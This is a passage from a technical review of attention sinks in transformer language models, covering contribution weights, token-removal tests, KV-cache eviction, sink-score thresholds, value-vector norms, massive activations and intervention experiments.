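These values sum to 1 over all heads and tokens together, so a head that adds little gets a small total.

The two versions can give different results for the same token. Suppose the layer has one other head, with an output of (−0.36, 0.73). The combined output is then (0, 1). The three tokens contribute 7%, 0% and 20% of it through the first head, and the other head contributes the remaining 73%. Token 2 supplies 71% of the first head's output, but all of it lies in a direction that the other head cancels. Token 1 opposes the first head's output but slightly reinforces the layer's. The per-head version is the right one for describing what a head does, and the all-head version is the right one for judging which tokens mattered to the layer.

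Neither version includes the residual connection or the feed-forward network. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) criticizes attention weights and the measures derived from them for this omission, and proposes a score called Value Zeroing that covers the entire layer.

### Removal tests

Cunningham and Cirone tested which measure best identifies the tokens a model needs by removing tokens according to each measure and recording the damage. They used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B) and two datasets, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages).

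They compared the attention weight, norm-weighted attention, norm-weighted attention divided by the norm of the layer's output, and the absolute value of the all-head contribution weight. They scored each token in a head by averaging each measure over the token's own position and all later ones. At each layer, they set the projected value vectors with the highest or lowest scores to zero. They kept the tokens in the text and did not recalculate the layer's attention weights, so the test removed what a token supplied without redistributing its attention. Each change carried through to the layers above.

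If a measure is good, removing the vectors it scores highest should raise perplexity a lot, and removing those it scores lowest should raise it only a little. On the mathematics problems, contribution weights did best on both tests in all four models and at every removal rate. Norm-weighted attention did better than the raw attention weight, and dividing by the output norm improved it slightly. Adding direction gave the largest gain. The ranking was much the same on FineWeb-Edu, with a partial exception for DeepSeek-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, contribution weights also allowed more vectors to be removed before accuracy fell on question-answering and reasoning benchmarks.

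Norm-weighted attention did not predict the damage best, even though setting one vector to zero changes the head's output by exactly $a_{ij} \lVert u_j \rVert$. One likely reason is that the test removes many vectors at once. The parts of the terms perpendicular to the output sum to zero over all tokens, so they partly cancel in a large group. The parts along the output, which contribution weights measure, add up.

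Cunningham and Cirone excluded attention sinks from the main test because deleting a sink does disproportionate harm. They protected the first token and every token whose vector had a cosine above 0.95 with it. When they lifted this protection, removing the vectors with the most attention made the models collapse at once, while removing those with the largest contribution weights caused a more gradual decline. The test counts more damage as evidence of a better measure, so this result favours the attention weight. Cunningham and Cirone instead interpret it as a sign that high attention weights on sinks are being mistaken for a sign of content. Both readings are defensible, since a sink can be indispensable to the model without carrying information about the text. Contribution weights don't detect this kind of importance. In Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, most of the measures ranked some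 of them among the least important tokens, and removing them caused early damage.

The comparison also left out the distance measure of Ferrando and colleagues, so its rank is unknown. The evidence is further limited because the tests come from the researchers who proposed contribution weights.

### How much each factor explains

Cunningham and Cirone also calculated how much of the variation in Llama-3.1-8B's contribution weights each factor explains. For each factor or product of factors, they fitted a straight line to millions of sampled contribution weights. The table gives $R^2$, the share of variance explained, for text from FineWeb-Edu.

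| Factors | All tokens | First token | Later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.449 |
| Relative norm | 0.000 | 0.027 | 0.000 |
| Cosine | 0.036 | 0.518 | 0.028 |
| Attention weight × relative norm | 0.489 | 0.157 | 0.579 |
| Attention weight × cosine | 0.305 | 0.611 | 0.834 |
| Relative norm × cosine | 0.020 | 0.725 | 0.021 |

For later tokens, the attention weight alone explains less than half of the variance. Multiplying it by the relative norm raises the share explained to 0.579, and multiplying it by the cosine instead raises it to 0.834. When the first token is included, the norm adds more than the cosine. This fits Mudarisov and colleagues' finding that norms are otherwise similar, with the sink as the main exception. Results on GSM8K were very close, with 0.455 for attention alone and 0.863 for attention multiplied by the cosine among later tokens.

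These figures show where the differences between contribution weights come from, but they can't validate the measure. A contribution weight is by definition the product of the three factors, so the factors together would explain 100% of the variance in any model, even if contribution weights had nothing to do with its predictions. The evidence for the measure comes from the removal tests.

Norm and direction also affect the entropy of the weights differently. Among later tokens in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average entropy was 2.61 for attention weights, 2.58 for norm-weighted attention and 2.27 for absolute contribution weights. Including norms hardly changed how concentrated the weights were, but including direction made them noticeably more concentrated. Norm-weighted attention may therefore be enough for someone who only wants to avoid overrating sinks, but ranking ordinary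 tokens against each other requires direction as well.

### Choosing which tokens to keep in memory

Value norms have also been used to save memory. As a language model generates text, it stores the key and value vectors of all earlier tokens in the KV cache, which grows with the length of the text. One way to shrink the cache is to delete the tokens that matter least. Early methods ranked tokens by attention alone. H2O adds up all the attention a token has received so far, while Scissorhands counts only the attention from a recent window.

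Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, multiplied these scores by the size of the token's value vector:

$$I_k = S_k \, \lVert v_k \rVert_1$$

Here $S_k$ is the attention score from H2O or Scissorhands. The value vector is unprojected, and its size is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, which worked better in trials than the Euclidean norm. The tests covered 16 English tasks with long inputs, such as question answering, summarisation and code completion, and kept half of the cache. With Llama-2-7B-chat, the new score beat H2O on 12 tasks and Scissorhands on 13. With Vicuna-7B, it beat H2O on 12 and Scissorhands on 14.

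Most of the differences were smaller than one point, but a few were large. On one task, adding the value norms to H2O raised Vicuna's score from 79.1 to 86.6, about the same as with the full cache. On the one task where Guo and colleagues varied the cache size, adding the norms helped mainly when they deleted relatively few tokens.

Guo and colleagues always keep the first few tokens, whatever their score under the formula, because sinks would often score too low to be kept and deleting them would damage the output.

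Their method also didn't work with grouped-query attention, a common design in which several query heads share one set of keys and values. *SelKV* (2026) adapts the idea by averaging the scores of the query heads that share a set, then keeps every token that at least one set selects, up to a limit for each layer. *DepthKV* (2026), which gives different layers different amounts of memory, ranks tokens both with and without value norms.

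Weighting attention by value norms doesn't always help. *KVCompose* (2025) reports that value norms differ by a factor of up to about 100 between tokens, but after testing the weighting in its own compression method, it concludes that attention alone is a reliable criterion. The wide range seems to conflict with the nearly constant norms that Mudarisov and colleagues found within each head, but it could come from sinks or from differences between heads. If so, the weighting would rarely change the order of the non-sink tokens in a head, and a method that keeps the sinks anyway would gain little from it.

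## Finding the sinks and measuring their value vectors

Methods that treat sinks separately often assume that the sinks are the first few tokens. This is usually a good guess for left-to-right language models, but it fails elsewhere. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) started from the same assumption for the image generator SD3 and found that the first position matched the strongest sink less than 0.1% of the time. It is safer to compute a score for every token in every head, choose a threshold, list the tokens above it, and compare their value norms with those of the other tokens in the same head.

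### The sink score

The sink score of a token is the average attention weight it receives from itself and all later tokens in one head. Gu and colleagues compute it for token $j$ in a text of $T$ tokens as

$$\sigma_j = \frac{1}{T - j + 1} \sum_{i=j}^{T} a_{ij}$$

The sum runs down column $j$ of the attention map, from the diagonal to the last row. For the three-token map in the first section, the scores are

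$$\sigma_1 = \frac{1 + 0.700 + 0.665}{3} = 0.788, \qquad \sigma_2 = \frac{0.300 + 0.090}{2} = 0.195, \qquad \sigma_3 = 0.245$$

The denominator is the number of tokens that can attend to token $j$. Without it, the first token would score higher because every other token can attend to it. The scores of the last few tokens are unreliable because each averages very few weights. The last token's score is only the weight it gives itself, so a high score there doesn't indicate a sink.

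Papers index tokens with different letters and start counting from either 0 or 1. Gu and colleagues call the first token 1. Others, including *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), call it 0, which makes the denominator for the same average $T - j$. Copying the formula above unchanged into code that counts from 0 barely changes the first token's score but halves the last token's.

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 1,024 scores for each token. Gu and colleagues summarise them by the share of heads in which the score exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$:

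$$\text{sink rate}_j = \frac{1}{LH} \sum_{l=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\sigma_j^{(l,h)} > \varepsilon\right]$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads per layer, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0.3, the first token was a sink in 99% of heads in Llama-3-8B, 97% in Mistral-7B, 92% in Llama-2-7B and 77% in GPT-2 XL. Even Pythia-14M, with 14 million parameters, had sinks.

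The subject of the text made almost no difference, and strings of random tokens still gave a rate of 91% in Llama-3-8B. But when Gu and colleagues used a single repeated token as the input, the rate fell to 0 in the Llama and Mistral models. They prove that all the tokens in these models then have the same hidden state, so none of them stands out and the attention spreads. GPT-2 XL adds a different vector at each position, which keeps the tokens distinct, and its rate was still 62%.

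### Threshold, text length and special tokens

Gu and colleagues say there is no principled way to find the best threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is strict but not very sensitive to the length of the text. Later studies have often used the same threshold. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies it to Mamba, a different kind of model whose computation can be rewritten as a table of weights.

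Text length affects whether a head is counted as having a sink, because the first token gets a large share of the attention in short texts even when the head doesn't favour it. Suppose a head divides its attention equally among the available tokens. The first token then receives weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on from successive tokens, which average 0.211 over 16 tokens, 0.074 over 64 and 0.007 over 1,024. With a threshold of 0.2, this head would have a sink in the 16-token text but not in the longer ones. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* and call for measures that take length into account. Until there is a standard one, sink rates are comparable only between texts of equal length. Gu and colleagues used texts of 64 tokens.

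Su and colleagues describe another rule, under which a token is a sink if the total attention it receives is more than $\tau$ times the average total over all tokens. They mention 1,000 as a value of $\tau$ in earlier work. For softmax weights the average is exactly 1, because each of the $T$ rows sums to 1 and there are $T$ columns. No token can receive a total above $T$, so with $\tau = 1{,}000$ no token could qualify as a sink in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses a threshold of 3, which excludes at least 96% of the tokens in a 64-token text. This threshold is not on the same scale as the 0.3 of Gu and colleagues, because an average attention weight cannot reach 3.

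A text may also have several sinks, as Cunningham and Cirone report for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. If two tokens each receive a quarter of a head's attention, both fall below the 0.3 threshold and the head appears to have no sink. A lower threshold would catch them. In their removal experiments, Cunningham and Cirone used a cosine test, which counts every token whose vector has a cosine above 0.95 with the first token's. This test also works when the attention is divided, but it finds only sinks that resemble the first token.

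Many tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, put a special beginning-of-sequence token (BOS) in front of every text. To separate the effect of BOS from the effect of being first, Kiya and colleagues swapped BOS with the 16th token in 100 Wikipedia passages of 64 tokens each. They also ran the models without BOS. The table gives sink rates at a threshold of 0.3.

| Model | First position, BOS in place | First position, BOS moved to 16th | 16th position, BOS moved there | First position, no BOS |
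|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93% | 92% | 76% | 93% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 99% | 89% | 43% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B | 98% | 17% | 64% | 3% |

In the two Llama models, the first position attracts attention whatever token is there, and moving the BOS token creates a second sink. In Mistral-7B, the sink depends mainly on the BOS token. A tokenizer setting can therefore determine whether the model's first token is a sink, and any study of sinks should report that setting.

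### How short the value vectors are

The next step is to divide the sink's value norm by that of a typical token in the same head:

$$\lambda = \frac{\lVert v_s \rVert}{\operatorname{median}_{j \ne s} \lVert v_j \rVert}$$

where $s$ is the sink. The comparison has to stay within one head, because one head's value vectors can be much longer than another's. If there are several sinks, it is better to leave all of them out of the median.

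Mudarisov and colleagues measured this ratio in their five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models and found a median between 0.05 and 0.30 for each. They describe the sink's value vector as 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one, but a ratio of 0.05 means 20 times shorter. They took the first token to be the sink without computing sink scores, and they measured the vectors before the output matrix. That matrix can change lengths unevenly, so the ratio may be different for projected value vectors. Some heads could also have a sink with a fairly long vector, which a median would not show.

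Even a short sink vector can produce a longer term than all the other tokens combined, if its weight is large enough. If the other tokens all have value norms of 1 and share a total weight of $1 - a$, their combined term has a norm of at most $1 - a$. The sink's term has a norm of $a\lambda$, which exceeds that limit when

$$a > \frac{1}{1 + \lambda}$$

For its term to be the larger one, the sink needs a weight above 0.95 when $\lambda = 0.05$, but only above 0.77 when $\lambda = 0.30$. The other tokens' terms usually cancel in part, so the sink's term can also be larger at lower weights. The ratio alone is therefore not enough to decide whether a head adds almost nothing at a given position.

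Cunningham and Cirone combined the weight with the value vector and averaged the first token's results over all layers, heads and positions of educational web pages:

| Measure | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.632 | 0.708 | 0.708 |
| Norm-weighted attention | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Contribution weight | 0.243 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token receives 71% of the attention but supplies only 14% of the output. However, Cunningham and Cirone report identical figures, to three decimal places, for the 3B and 8B models. This is very unlikely for two different models, and the entropies they report for the two do differ, so one set of figures may be a copying error. Their discussion quotes the figures for the 8B model, which suggests that any error is in the 3B set.

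The 1B model's results also contradict their summary that contribution weights reduce the first token's share further than norm-weighted attention does. Its contribution figure is 0.243, well above the norm-weighted 0.147. However, the three measures are not fully comparable. Attention and norm-weighted attention are averaged over heads, while contribution weights are added up over heads because they sum to 1 across the whole layer. Norm-weighted attention is also a length, and Cunningham and Cirone do not state whether they converted it to a share for this table. Contribution weights have signs, so positive and negative values may partly cancel in the average. The first token contributes much less than its attention weight suggests, but the exact factor is uncertain.

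The sink also makes attention look more concentrated than it is among the other tokens. In the 8B model, the average entropy of the attention weights was 1.21 with the first token included and 2.61 without it.

### Why a head needs a harmless target

The most common explanation for sinks' short value vectors is that attention heads use sinks for no-ops. A head's attention weights must sum to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to add, and putting that weight on a token with a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the output.

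*Quantizable Transformers: Removing Outliers by Helping Attention Heads Do Nothing* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) made this argument. Softmax makes it hard for a head to do nothing, because it never gives a token a weight of exactly 0. For a head to put 99% of its weight on the sink when 1,000 other tokens all have the same score, the sink's score must be higher than theirs by $\ln(99 \times 1{,}000)$, or about 11.5. Shrinking the remaining 1% further requires a larger gap.

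In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024), Tianyu Guo, Pai and colleagues applied the idea to whole heads. (This is a different Guo from the one who studied the KV cache.) A head is dormant on a text if it attends to the sink and its output is close to zero, and active if it draws on other tokens. Mudarisov and colleagues cite this work among the earlier observations of "value-state drain", the shrinking of a sink's value vector. The five-model comparison extends those observations, each of which came from a single model.

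Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a no-op requires a short sink vector if the attention is concentrated enough. Suppose the sink receives a weight of at least $1 - \eta$, the head output has a norm of at most $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$. The sink's term equals the output minus the other tokens' terms, so

$$(1 - \eta)\lVert v_s \rVert \le \delta + \eta V, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \eta V}{1 - \eta}$$

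If $V$ is 1 and the output may be at most 0.1, a sink with 95% of the weight must have a value norm below 0.16. With 70% of the weight, close to the Llama average, the limit rises to 0.57. A sink vector near that limit could still give a small output if the other tokens' terms cancelled most of its contribution. The proof therefore limits the sink's value norm tightly only in heads that concentrate strongly on the sink.

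To see which solution training finds when several are possible, Fesser and colleagues trained a single attention head on an invented task with random vectors as inputs. The head had to output zero at positions where the input pointed broadly in the same direction as a fixed hidden vector, and reproduce the input everywhere else, so a head that was always inactive would fail. In every run they tested, the head learned to direct attention from the zero-output positions to a sink whose value norm approached zero, rather than spread it over several tokens whose value vectors cancelled. The product of the query and key matrices also developed one dominant direction, which is consistent with the head detecting the inputs that require a zero output and raising the sink's score in response.

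This shows that ordinary training can produce a near-zero value vector when a task requires a conditional no-op. But the task was designed to require one, so the result doesn't show that heads in language models need one too. Experiments that change the attention mechanism provide better evidence. Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, which computes each weight separately and doesn't make the weights sum to 1. No sinks emerged in models of up to 1 billion parameters.

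Gated attention keeps softmax but multiplies the result by a learned factor, so a head can reduce its output without a sink. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* reports a sink rate of only about 2% for a model with this design. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), sinks disappeared when the gate depended on the token's current hidden state and each head had its own factor, with almost no effect on perplexity. Sinks remained strong when the gate depended only on the token's position or initial embedding. Using a single factor for all the heads at a position also left more sinks than giving each head its own. We would expect this pattern if sinks let each head add output for some tokens and little or nothing for others.

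A sink can also distribute information to the whole input instead of acting as a no-op. Fesser and colleagues call this a broadcast sink. They trained a two-layer model to add a rotated copy of one selected token to every position. One layer again formed a sink, but its value norm was about 5.5, the same as that of the other tokens. They found both types of sink in DINOv2-G, a large vision model. Some sinks, mostly in the early and middle layers, had value norms below a fifth of the usual size, while others in the deeper layers had ordinary value norms. The two types look alike on an attention map. The pretrained models in the study were vision models rather than language models, so we don't know how common broadcast sinks are in the models that hallucination detectors examine. But the results are a good reason to measure a sink's value norm instead of assuming it is small.

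### Massive activations and normalisation

In many language models, the tokens that become sinks also have massive activations, a few entries of the hidden state that are orders of magnitude larger than usual. Gu and colleagues found that in Llama-3-8B, the first token's hidden state has a much larger norm than other tokens' from about the second layer on, but its value vectors have much smaller norms. This is possible because each layer normalises the hidden state before computing queries, keys and values.

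Sun and colleagues traced the process through several Llama and Qwen models. In Llama-2-7B, the feed-forward network of the second layer creates the extreme entries. It multiplies two linear functions of its input, and for a few output entries the result is close to

$$c\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

where $x$ is the normalised input, $s$ is a fixed direction and $c$ is a very large number. The few extreme entries share almost the same direction $s$, so they all become large together, and only in tokens that point that way. Later layers add comparatively little to these entries, which therefore stay in the residual stream until the 31st of the 32 layers adds values of similar size and opposite sign.

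Llama models use a form of normalisation called RMSNorm. Leaving aside a learned rescaling of each entry, it turns a hidden state $r$ with $d$ entries into

$$x = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

For example, normalisation turns the invented hidden states (1000, 1, −2, 1.5) and (1000, −3, 0.5, 2) into about (2, 0.002, −0.004, 0.003) and (2, −0.006, 0.001, 0.004), which are both close to (2, 0, 0, 0). In real models several entries are extreme, but they keep nearly the same proportions from token to token, so normalisation again produces an almost constant vector with few non-zero entries. This also explains why the cosine test can recognise additional sinks.

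Multiplying (2, 0, 0, 0) by the matrix $W_K$ gives twice its first row, so the key is nearly the same in every text. Sun and colleagues argue that this makes it easy for a head to learn queries that match the key. The value vector is likewise close to twice the first row of $W_V$. Training can therefore make the sink's value vector short by keeping that row short, without much effect on ordinary tokens, whose inputs use all the rows. The large hidden state makes the sink's input distinctive enough for training to treat it separately, but it does not shorten the value vector by itself, since RMSNorm gives every token an input of the same length, $\sqrt{d}$.

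Massive activations are one way to make a sink but not a requirement. Sun and colleagues trained models of 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens and changed the normalisation:

| Normalisation | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Also after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| As above, but with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
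| Replaced by a function that limits each entry separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

(A block here is the attention part or the feed-forward part of a layer.) The largest activations shrank to between a seventh and a fortieth of their former size, but the sinks remained and were even more common in the last model. Training for twice as long also increased the sink rate, to 63.3%, while halving the largest activation. Sinks and massive activations often occur together because of how current models normalise their hidden states, so a detector that looks for massive activations could miss sinks in a model with a different design.

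Head size had a much stronger effect on the sink rate, which fell from 46.0% with 128 entries per head to 4.1% with 8. This is presumably because a small head has too little room to keep the sink's key apart from the other keys. Sun and colleagues reported perplexity, sink rate and the largest activation for all these models, but not value norms, so it remains an open question whether sinks without massive activations also have short value vectors.

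### Why sinks form at the first position

The need for a harmless target doesn't explain why that target is usually the first token. One possible reason, which Xiao and colleagues had pointed out, is that all later tokens can attend to it. Gu and colleagues compare the first token to a constant added to the head's calculation, in that the token absorbs surplus attention while its value vector contributes little to the head's output.

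Kiya and colleagues looked for what makes the first position a sink. They first tested position encoding, the rotation of queries and keys that encodes a token's position in Llama and similar models. They gave the first token's key the rotation of a randomly chosen later position and ran five models without a BOS token. The sink rate changed by less than 3 percentage points in four of the models but rose from 3% to 15% in Mistral-7B. The rotation of the first key is therefore not the main cause, although the test left the queries unchanged.

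They then tested what they call self-concentration. The first token can attend only to itself, so its weight on itself is always 1. When they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer, it became a sink too. Its sink rate rose from less than 1% to 84% in Llama-2-7B, 74% in Llama-3.2-3B, 51% in Qwen2-7B and 47% in Pythia-1B. In Mistral-7B it rose only from 4% to 15%. Massive activations appeared at the same position.

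Kiya and colleagues suggest that the decisive factor is the resulting head output. An ordinary token receives a mixture of value vectors, while a token that attends only to itself receives its own value vector unmixed. Texts made of one repeated token allow a test, because all their value vectors are the same and the head output is therefore unmixed even if the attention is spread out. In Llama-3.2-3B, every token of such a text had massive activations. When they inserted a different token near the beginning, the massive activations subsided at the positions after it. Three of the five models behaved this way consistently, but in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B the effect was weaker and depended on the tokens used. This also explains why repetition reduced the sink rate to 0 in the experiment by Gu and colleagues, because if every token looks like a sink, none receives an unusual share of the attention.

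The analysis by Sun and colleagues supports this account. The first token attends only to itself, so it passes through the same linear map in every text, and they found that this map pushes it towards the direction $s$ that triggers massive activations. They tested the whole vocabulary of seven models, and more than 98% of the tokens developed massive activations in the first position. Their explanation also covers periods and line breaks, which can become sinks later in a text. In the early layers these tokens attend mostly to themselves, much as the first token does. Kiya and colleagues leave open whether their own account covers such cases.

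However, self-concentration cannot be the whole explanation. Gu and colleagues also trained a model in which the first five tokens could attend to one another, so the first token was not limited to attending to itself. Sinks still formed, but among all five tokens instead of only on the first.

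## Testing what a sink with a short value vector does

A sink's value vector is often 3 to 20 times shorter than those of the other tokens in the same head, but we can't tell from length alone whether the model relies on the sink. The sink's short value vectors enter the output of many heads at almost every position, and these small additions can accumulate over the layers. The sink also holds attention that would otherwise go to other tokens. Interventions on the sink can separate these two effects.

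### Three ways to disable a sink

Let $a$ be the sink's attention weight at some position and $u_1$ its projected value vector. Let $w$ be the average of the other tokens' projected value vectors, weighted by their shares of the remaining attention. The head's output is then

$$o = a\,u_1 + (1-a)\,w, \qquad w = \sum_{j>1} \frac{a_j}{1-a}\,u_j$$

Each intervention changes a different part of this sum. In the invented example below, the sink has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.2, $w$ has length 1, and the cosine between the two vectors is −0.2.

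| Intervention | Output | Length of the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | $a\,u_1 + (1-a)\,w$ | 0.19 |
| Halve the sink's value vector | $\tfrac{1}{2}a\,u_1 + (1-a)\,w$ | 0.12 |
| Delete the sink's value vector | $(1-a)\,w$ | 0.10 |
| Block attention to the sink | $w$ | 1.00 |

Shrinking the sink's value vector does not change the attention weights in that layer, so the test isolates what the vector adds. Scaling the vector by several factors between 1 and 0 also shows whether the damage grows with the size of the change.

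Deleting the sink's value vector is the same as scaling it to zero. Deleting it in all layers measures how much the whole model depends on it, but the changes compound. Each altered output affects the queries and keys of the layers above, so their attention maps can change too. The first token also loses its own attention update, because it attends only to itself.

Blocking sets the sink's score to minus infinity before softmax. This removes the sink's vector and multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-a)$, which is 10 in the example. Deletion and blocking produce output vectors that differ only in length, so comparing them isolates the effect of redistributing the attention.

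The cache experiment by Xiao and colleagues was a blocking test. Perplexity rose above 5,000 once the model could no longer attend to the first tokens. Because the test combined both effects, it can't show how much of that rise came from losing the value vectors.

### Results in language and vision models

Cunningham and Cirone ran the shrinking test on Llama-3.1-8B. They multiplied the first token's value vector by factors between 1 and 0 in layers 2 to 30, where the model has sinks, and measured perplexity on 128 educational web texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank. They argue that shrinking the vector should have made little difference if the sink only absorbed attention.

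The test shows that the model uses the vector, but not what purpose it serves. Shrinking the vector reduces any part that opposes the other tokens' value vectors and any part at right angles to them, so the test can't separate their effects. The sink's value vector is also nearly the same in every text, so it could work like a bias, a constant that the layers above have adapted to during training. Removing a constant from 29 layers would probably raise perplexity whatever its direction. Two further tests could separate these explanations. One would replace the vector with its average over many texts, which should not raise perplexity if the vector is a constant. The other would change the vector's direction but keep its length.

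In Cunningham and Cirone's removal experiments, the models collapsed once the deleted vectors included sinks. The deletions left each layer's attention weights unchanged, so this collapse has a different immediate cause from the one in the cache experiment. However, the experiments don't isolate the effect of deleting the sink's vector, because other vectors were deleted at the same time.

The deletions also included the earliest layers, where the first token's attention to itself helps to trigger the massive activations that make it a sink. Deleting its value vector there may stop the sink from forming, and attention in later layers could then spread to other tokens. Comparing the attention maps before and after the deletion could show whether this happens.

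Fesser and colleagues ran a fuller set of interventions, but on vision transformers. They measured how much each intervention changed the final representations of the image patches, separately for no-op-like sinks and for broadcast-like sinks, whose value vectors have ordinary length.

| Intervention | No-op-like sinks | Broadcast-like sinks |
|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value vector to zero | Little change | Large change |
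| Replace it with the head's average sink vector or one from another image | Little change | Much smaller change than with an ordinary token's vector |
| Replace it with an ordinary token's vector | Large change | Large change |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large change | Large change |

The model needed the no-op-like sinks to take up attention and to have short value vectors, but it hardly mattered whether those vectors were exactly zero. The broadcast-like sinks added something the model used, and most of it was the same for every image, which fits the idea of a constant bias.

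The vision results and the Llama result don't necessarily conflict. Cunningham and Cirone shrank the first token's value vector in every head, whether it was already almost zero or longer. A minority of heads with a useful sink vector could account for the rise in perplexity. The experiments also measured different outcomes, and a change too small to notice in a patch representation might still affect next-token probabilities.

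### Value vectors that point against the others

Cunningham and Cirone propose that the direction of the sink's vector explains why it matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the projected value vector of the first token has a cosine of about −0.2 with those of later tokens, while the later tokens' vectors have a cosine of about +0.2 with each other. The sink's vector therefore points slightly against a direction that the later tokens share.

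Mudarisov and colleagues also found a negative median cosine, about −0.1 to −0.2, between the unprojected value vectors of the sink and other tokens in five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models. The median cosine among the other tokens was about 0.1 in the Llama and Mistral models and 0.4 in the Gemma models. The negative median in all five models is notable even though a single cosine of −0.1 would not be, since two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.09 of zero. Mudarisov and colleagues interpret the sink's vector as a learned subtraction rather than a pure no-op, but they did not change any sink vectors to test this.

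Even a cosine of 0.2 between ordinary tokens matters, because attention averages many of them. The average of 100 vectors of length 1 has a length of 0.10 if they are all at right angles, but 0.46 if every pair has a cosine of 0.2. Many small attention weights on irrelevant tokens can therefore add up to a noticeable push in the shared direction, which Cunningham and Cirone call semantic drift. They suggest that the sink cancels it.

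To support this, they plotted head outputs relative to the shared direction. With the sink in place, the short outputs lay outside the cone around that direction that contains 90% of the other tokens' value vectors. After they set the sink's value vector to zero, the short outputs fell inside the cone. This shift is weak evidence that the sink has a function, because the geometry makes the shift almost inevitable. Without the sink, the output is a sum of the other tokens' value vectors with positive weights, and a positively weighted sum of vectors inside a cone is also inside it.

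### The length of the output as the sink takes more attention

If the sink's vector were exactly zero, a head's output would shrink steadily as the sink's share $a$ rose, and it would vanish at $a = 1$. With a short but non-zero vector, the output can be shortest before the sink has all the attention. To see why, take the squared length of $o = a\,u_1 + (1-a)\,w$:

$$\lVert o \rVert^2 = a^2 \lVert u_1 \rVert^2 + 2a(1-a)\,(u_1 \cdot w) + (1-a)^2 \lVert w \rVert^2$$

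Write $s = \lVert u_1 \rVert$ for the length of the sink's projected value vector, $k = \lVert w \rVert$ for the length of the other tokens' weighted average, and $g = u_1 \cdot w$ for the dot product of the two. Then

$$\lVert o \rVert = \sqrt{a^2 s^2 + 2a(1-a)\,g + (1-a)^2 k^2}$$

The formula is exact at any single position, and it gives one curve for the whole head if $k$ and $g$ stay about the same from position to position. Cunningham and Cirone checked this by fitting straight lines against the sink's share, and the fits explained most of the variance in most layers. But the quantities they fitted, $(1-a)k$ and $(1-a)g$, both contain the factor $1-a$, so part of the good fit follows from how those quantities are defined. Their main text also describes $k$ as the average length of the individual vectors, but the derivation requires the length of the average vector, which is smaller whenever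 the vectors point in different directions.

Setting the derivative of the squared length to zero gives the share at which the output is shortest:

$$a_{\min} = \frac{k^2 - g}{k^2 - 2g + s^2}$$

If $s = 0.2$, $k = 1$ and $g = -0.04$ (a cosine of −0.2), the output is shortest at $a = 1.04/1.12 \approx 0.93$, where its length is about 0.185. At $a = 1$, only the sink's vector remains and the length is 0.2. In one head of Llama-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Cirone also found the shortest outputs at sink weights well below 1.

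They attribute this early minimum to the opposing direction, but it can occur without opposition. As $a$ rises, the output moves along a straight line from $w$ to $u_1$. It is shortest at $u_1$ only if $g \ge s^2$, which means that the cosine between the two vectors must be at least $s/k$, or 0.2 in the example. If $u_1$ is at right angles to $w$, the output is shortest before it reaches $u_1$, at $a = 0.96$.

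Pointing the sink's value vector opposite to $w$ doesn't shorten the output much either. The next table compares this sink with one whose value vector has the same length but is at right angles to $w$, and with one whose value vector is exactly zero.

| Sink's share of attention | Opposing sink ($g=-0.04$) | Sink at right angles ($g=0$) | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.490 | 0.510 | 0.500 |
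| 0.70 | 0.305 | 0.331 | 0.300 |
| 0.90 | 0.188 | 0.206 | 0.100 |
| 0.93 | 0.185 | 0.199 | 0.070 |
| 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.000 |

Nearly all the shortening comes from the attention that the sink takes away from the other tokens. The opposing vector shortens the output more than a zero vector would when the sink's share of attention is below two thirds, and less when it is above.

Opposition has a larger effect on the output's direction, especially when the remaining attention is spread over many tokens. If those tokens' vectors have length 1 and pairwise cosines of 0.2, $k$ falls to about 0.45 while $g$ stays at −0.04. The output is then shortest when the sink's share of attention is 0.75. At a share of 0.7, the sink cancels nearly half of the output's component along the other tokens' shared direction, and at about 0.83 it cancels all of it. What remains is mostly the part of the sink's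 vector at right angles to that direction. If the sink's vector has an active role, this arithmetic suggests that the role is to remove a particular component rather than to make the output as small as possible.

### Opposing the other tokens with a positive contribution

In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's average contribution weight is +0.142, which seems to contradict the idea that it opposes the other tokens. But contribution weights compare a token with the output, which includes the sink's own term. For a single head, the sink's contribution weight is

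$$c_1 = \frac{a\left(a s^2 + (1-a)\,g\right)}{\lVert o \rVert^2}$$

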